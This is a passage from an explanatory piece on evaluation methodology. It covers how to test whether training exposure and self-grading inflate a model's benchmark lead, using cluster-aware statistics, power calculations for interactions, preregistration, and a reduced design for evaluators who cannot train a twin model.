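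In one of the paper's examples, which uses simulated data, a fictional researcher called Florence wants to know whether a grader built on model A favours model A's answers. She compares its grades for answers from models A and B with those from a grader built on model B and with her own. The analysis shows that model A is better and that both automated graders are stricter than Florence. Grader A also seems to favour model A over model B, but the credible intervals for the two pairings partly overlap, so Dubois and colleagues say she needs more data for a firm conclusion.

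In the example, three graders and two models give only six average positions, but the formula has ten free effects to explain them. The starting assumptions therefore affect how much of a high score is attributed to the model and how much to the pairing, a weakness that matters for the ledger experiment. A comparison across graders, like the one in *K-Bench*, is safer because the general effects of grader and model cancel.

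The ledger group could add exposure, wording, their interactions and a question effect to the framework. It should then convert the results back into percentage points, because an interaction can look different in log-odds, the scale that such models use. Suppose self-grading raises one pass rate from 50% to 60% and another from 90% to 96%. The second gain is smaller in points but more than twice as large in log-odds. More generally, Uri Simonsohn notes on the statistics blog Data Colada that the sign of an interaction in this kind of regression need not match the sign of its effect on the outcome.

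### Repeated answers and sample size

Each model should answer every question several times. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which uses three runs, explains that an analyst with only one run can't distinguish random noise from a real tendency of one grader to favour one model on one question. Regrading the same answer is also useful, since *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in model graders' scores to noise within the same question.

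The benefit of repeating each question depends on how much of the variance comes from differences between questions. If that share is r, answering each question K times leaves r + (1 − r)/K of the original variance. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found values of r from 0.59 to 0.95 on a code benchmark. Five answers per question would cut the variance by a third when r is 0.59, but by only 4% when it is 0.95.

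If one independent grader happens to favor the exposed model, adding more answers or questions will not remove that bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that only adding graders reduces this kind of error, so the group should use several independent graders.

The analysis must also treat all the answers to a question, in both wordings, as one cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for paraphrases by resampling whole questions, because paraphrases of the same question aren't independent. Ignoring clusters can make results look far too precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for clusters roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

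Detecting an interaction takes a much larger sample than detecting a main effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that, in a balanced experiment, the estimate of an interaction between two factors has twice the standard error of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it equally reliably takes 16 times the sample. By the same arithmetic, the estimate of an interaction among three factors has four times the standard error of a main effect.

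Miller gives a formula for the number of questions. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, it is roughly:

questions = 7.85 × variance of the difference / difference²

In Miller's illustration, the difference between two models' scores on a question has a variance of 1/9, and detecting a gap of 3 points takes 969 questions. If each lead in the ledger experiment has the same variance and the leads vary independently, the group would need:

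| Quantity | Size | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lead with held-out wording and the independent grader | 5 points | 350 |
| Fall in the lead from changing the wording, with the independent grader | 7 points | 360 |
| Fall in the lead from changing the grader, with the original wording | 4 points | 1,090 |
| Interaction of exposure, wording and grader | 1 point | 35,000 |

The last two figures are probably too high, because different graders mark the same answers and their results will tend to be correlated. But even if the interaction were no noisier than a single lead, testing it would take about 8,700 questions. The ledger benchmark has a few hundred, so the group should report the interaction with a wide interval and not test whether it is zero.

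The group has to test directly whether the lead changes between the original and held-out wording. A common shortcut is to conclude that the wording mattered because the lead is significant with the original wording and not with the held-out wording. Another Data Colada post calls this bad reasoning. The two leads may be almost equal but fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

### Fixing the hypotheses in advance

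Eight conditions, several graders and two ways of coding the variables give an analyst many chances to find something interesting, so the group should publish the main comparisons it plans to make before it collects any scores, as İşcan did with the Popper skill. It might predict, for instance, that held-out wording will cut the independently graded lead by at least 3 points.

The plan can also specify what the group will conclude if a prediction fails. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the researchers fixed the direction and expected size of each result, along with replacement wording for each possible failure, before running the final test once. One prediction about the order of the evaluations held only in part, and they reported it that way. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locks the prompts, pass criteria and grading scripts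 as well. Locking the criteria is sensible when they are written in ordinary language, because a small change of wording can alter which models pass.

The group also has to decide how small an effect must be to count as negligible. Dubois and colleagues mention a common convention of about ±0.18 in log-odds. At a pass rate of 70%, that is nearly 4 percentage points, which is as large as the grader's effect on the lead in the example, so the ledger group would need a narrower margin.

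### A reduced version without a twin

Most evaluators can't train a twin, but they can still vary the wording and the grader. They would give both versions of the test to Model A and several models from other developers, then have all of these models, plus some graders outside the comparison, grade every answer. They could then analyze the grades with the regression that Chae and colleagues fitted to their story selections, which adjusts for grader and model and includes an "own work" term. They would add a term for the wording and one for the interaction between wording and "own work".

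This would show whether Model A's score depends on the wording and whether Model A favours its own answers. It wouldn't show that training on ledger theory caused either effect. In the invented results, the exposed model loses 9 points when the independent grader marks the held-out version, but the twin loses 2. Without the twin, an evaluator could easily attribute all 9 points to exposure. Running the same kind of renaming on an unrelated task would partly correct this error.

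The reduced version also can't show whether studying the theory improved Model A's reasoning. Model A's lead over a rival on the held-out version could come from its larger size, better data or any other difference between the two models. The reduced version also can't show whether exposure made Model A a more biased grader, since nobody knows how Model A would have graded without the training.

Evaluators can recover part of the causal evidence by putting the exposure in the prompt. They would take a model that doesn't know ledger theory and give it a summary of the theory in some runs and an unrelated text of the same length in others. Any difference between the two sets of runs would be an effect of the summary, but months of training may have effects that a page in the prompt doesn't.

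A developer who can do only one training run could instead include texts about half of ledger theory's terms and leave out the rest. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) similarly put several experiments into a single run, including one that inserted some benchmark questions up to 144 times and held back 10,000 others as a control. This works less well for a theory than for separate questions, because a text about closing balances will probably teach the model something about open debts.

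Outsiders can also register their plan before the next model comes out, which prevents them from adjusting the analysis to suit the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried its method on 14 existing models, registered the full protocol in March 2026 and then tested six models released later. An evaluator with held-out wording should keep it out of the public plan, because the next model may train on it, and publish only a digital fingerprint of the file that contains it.
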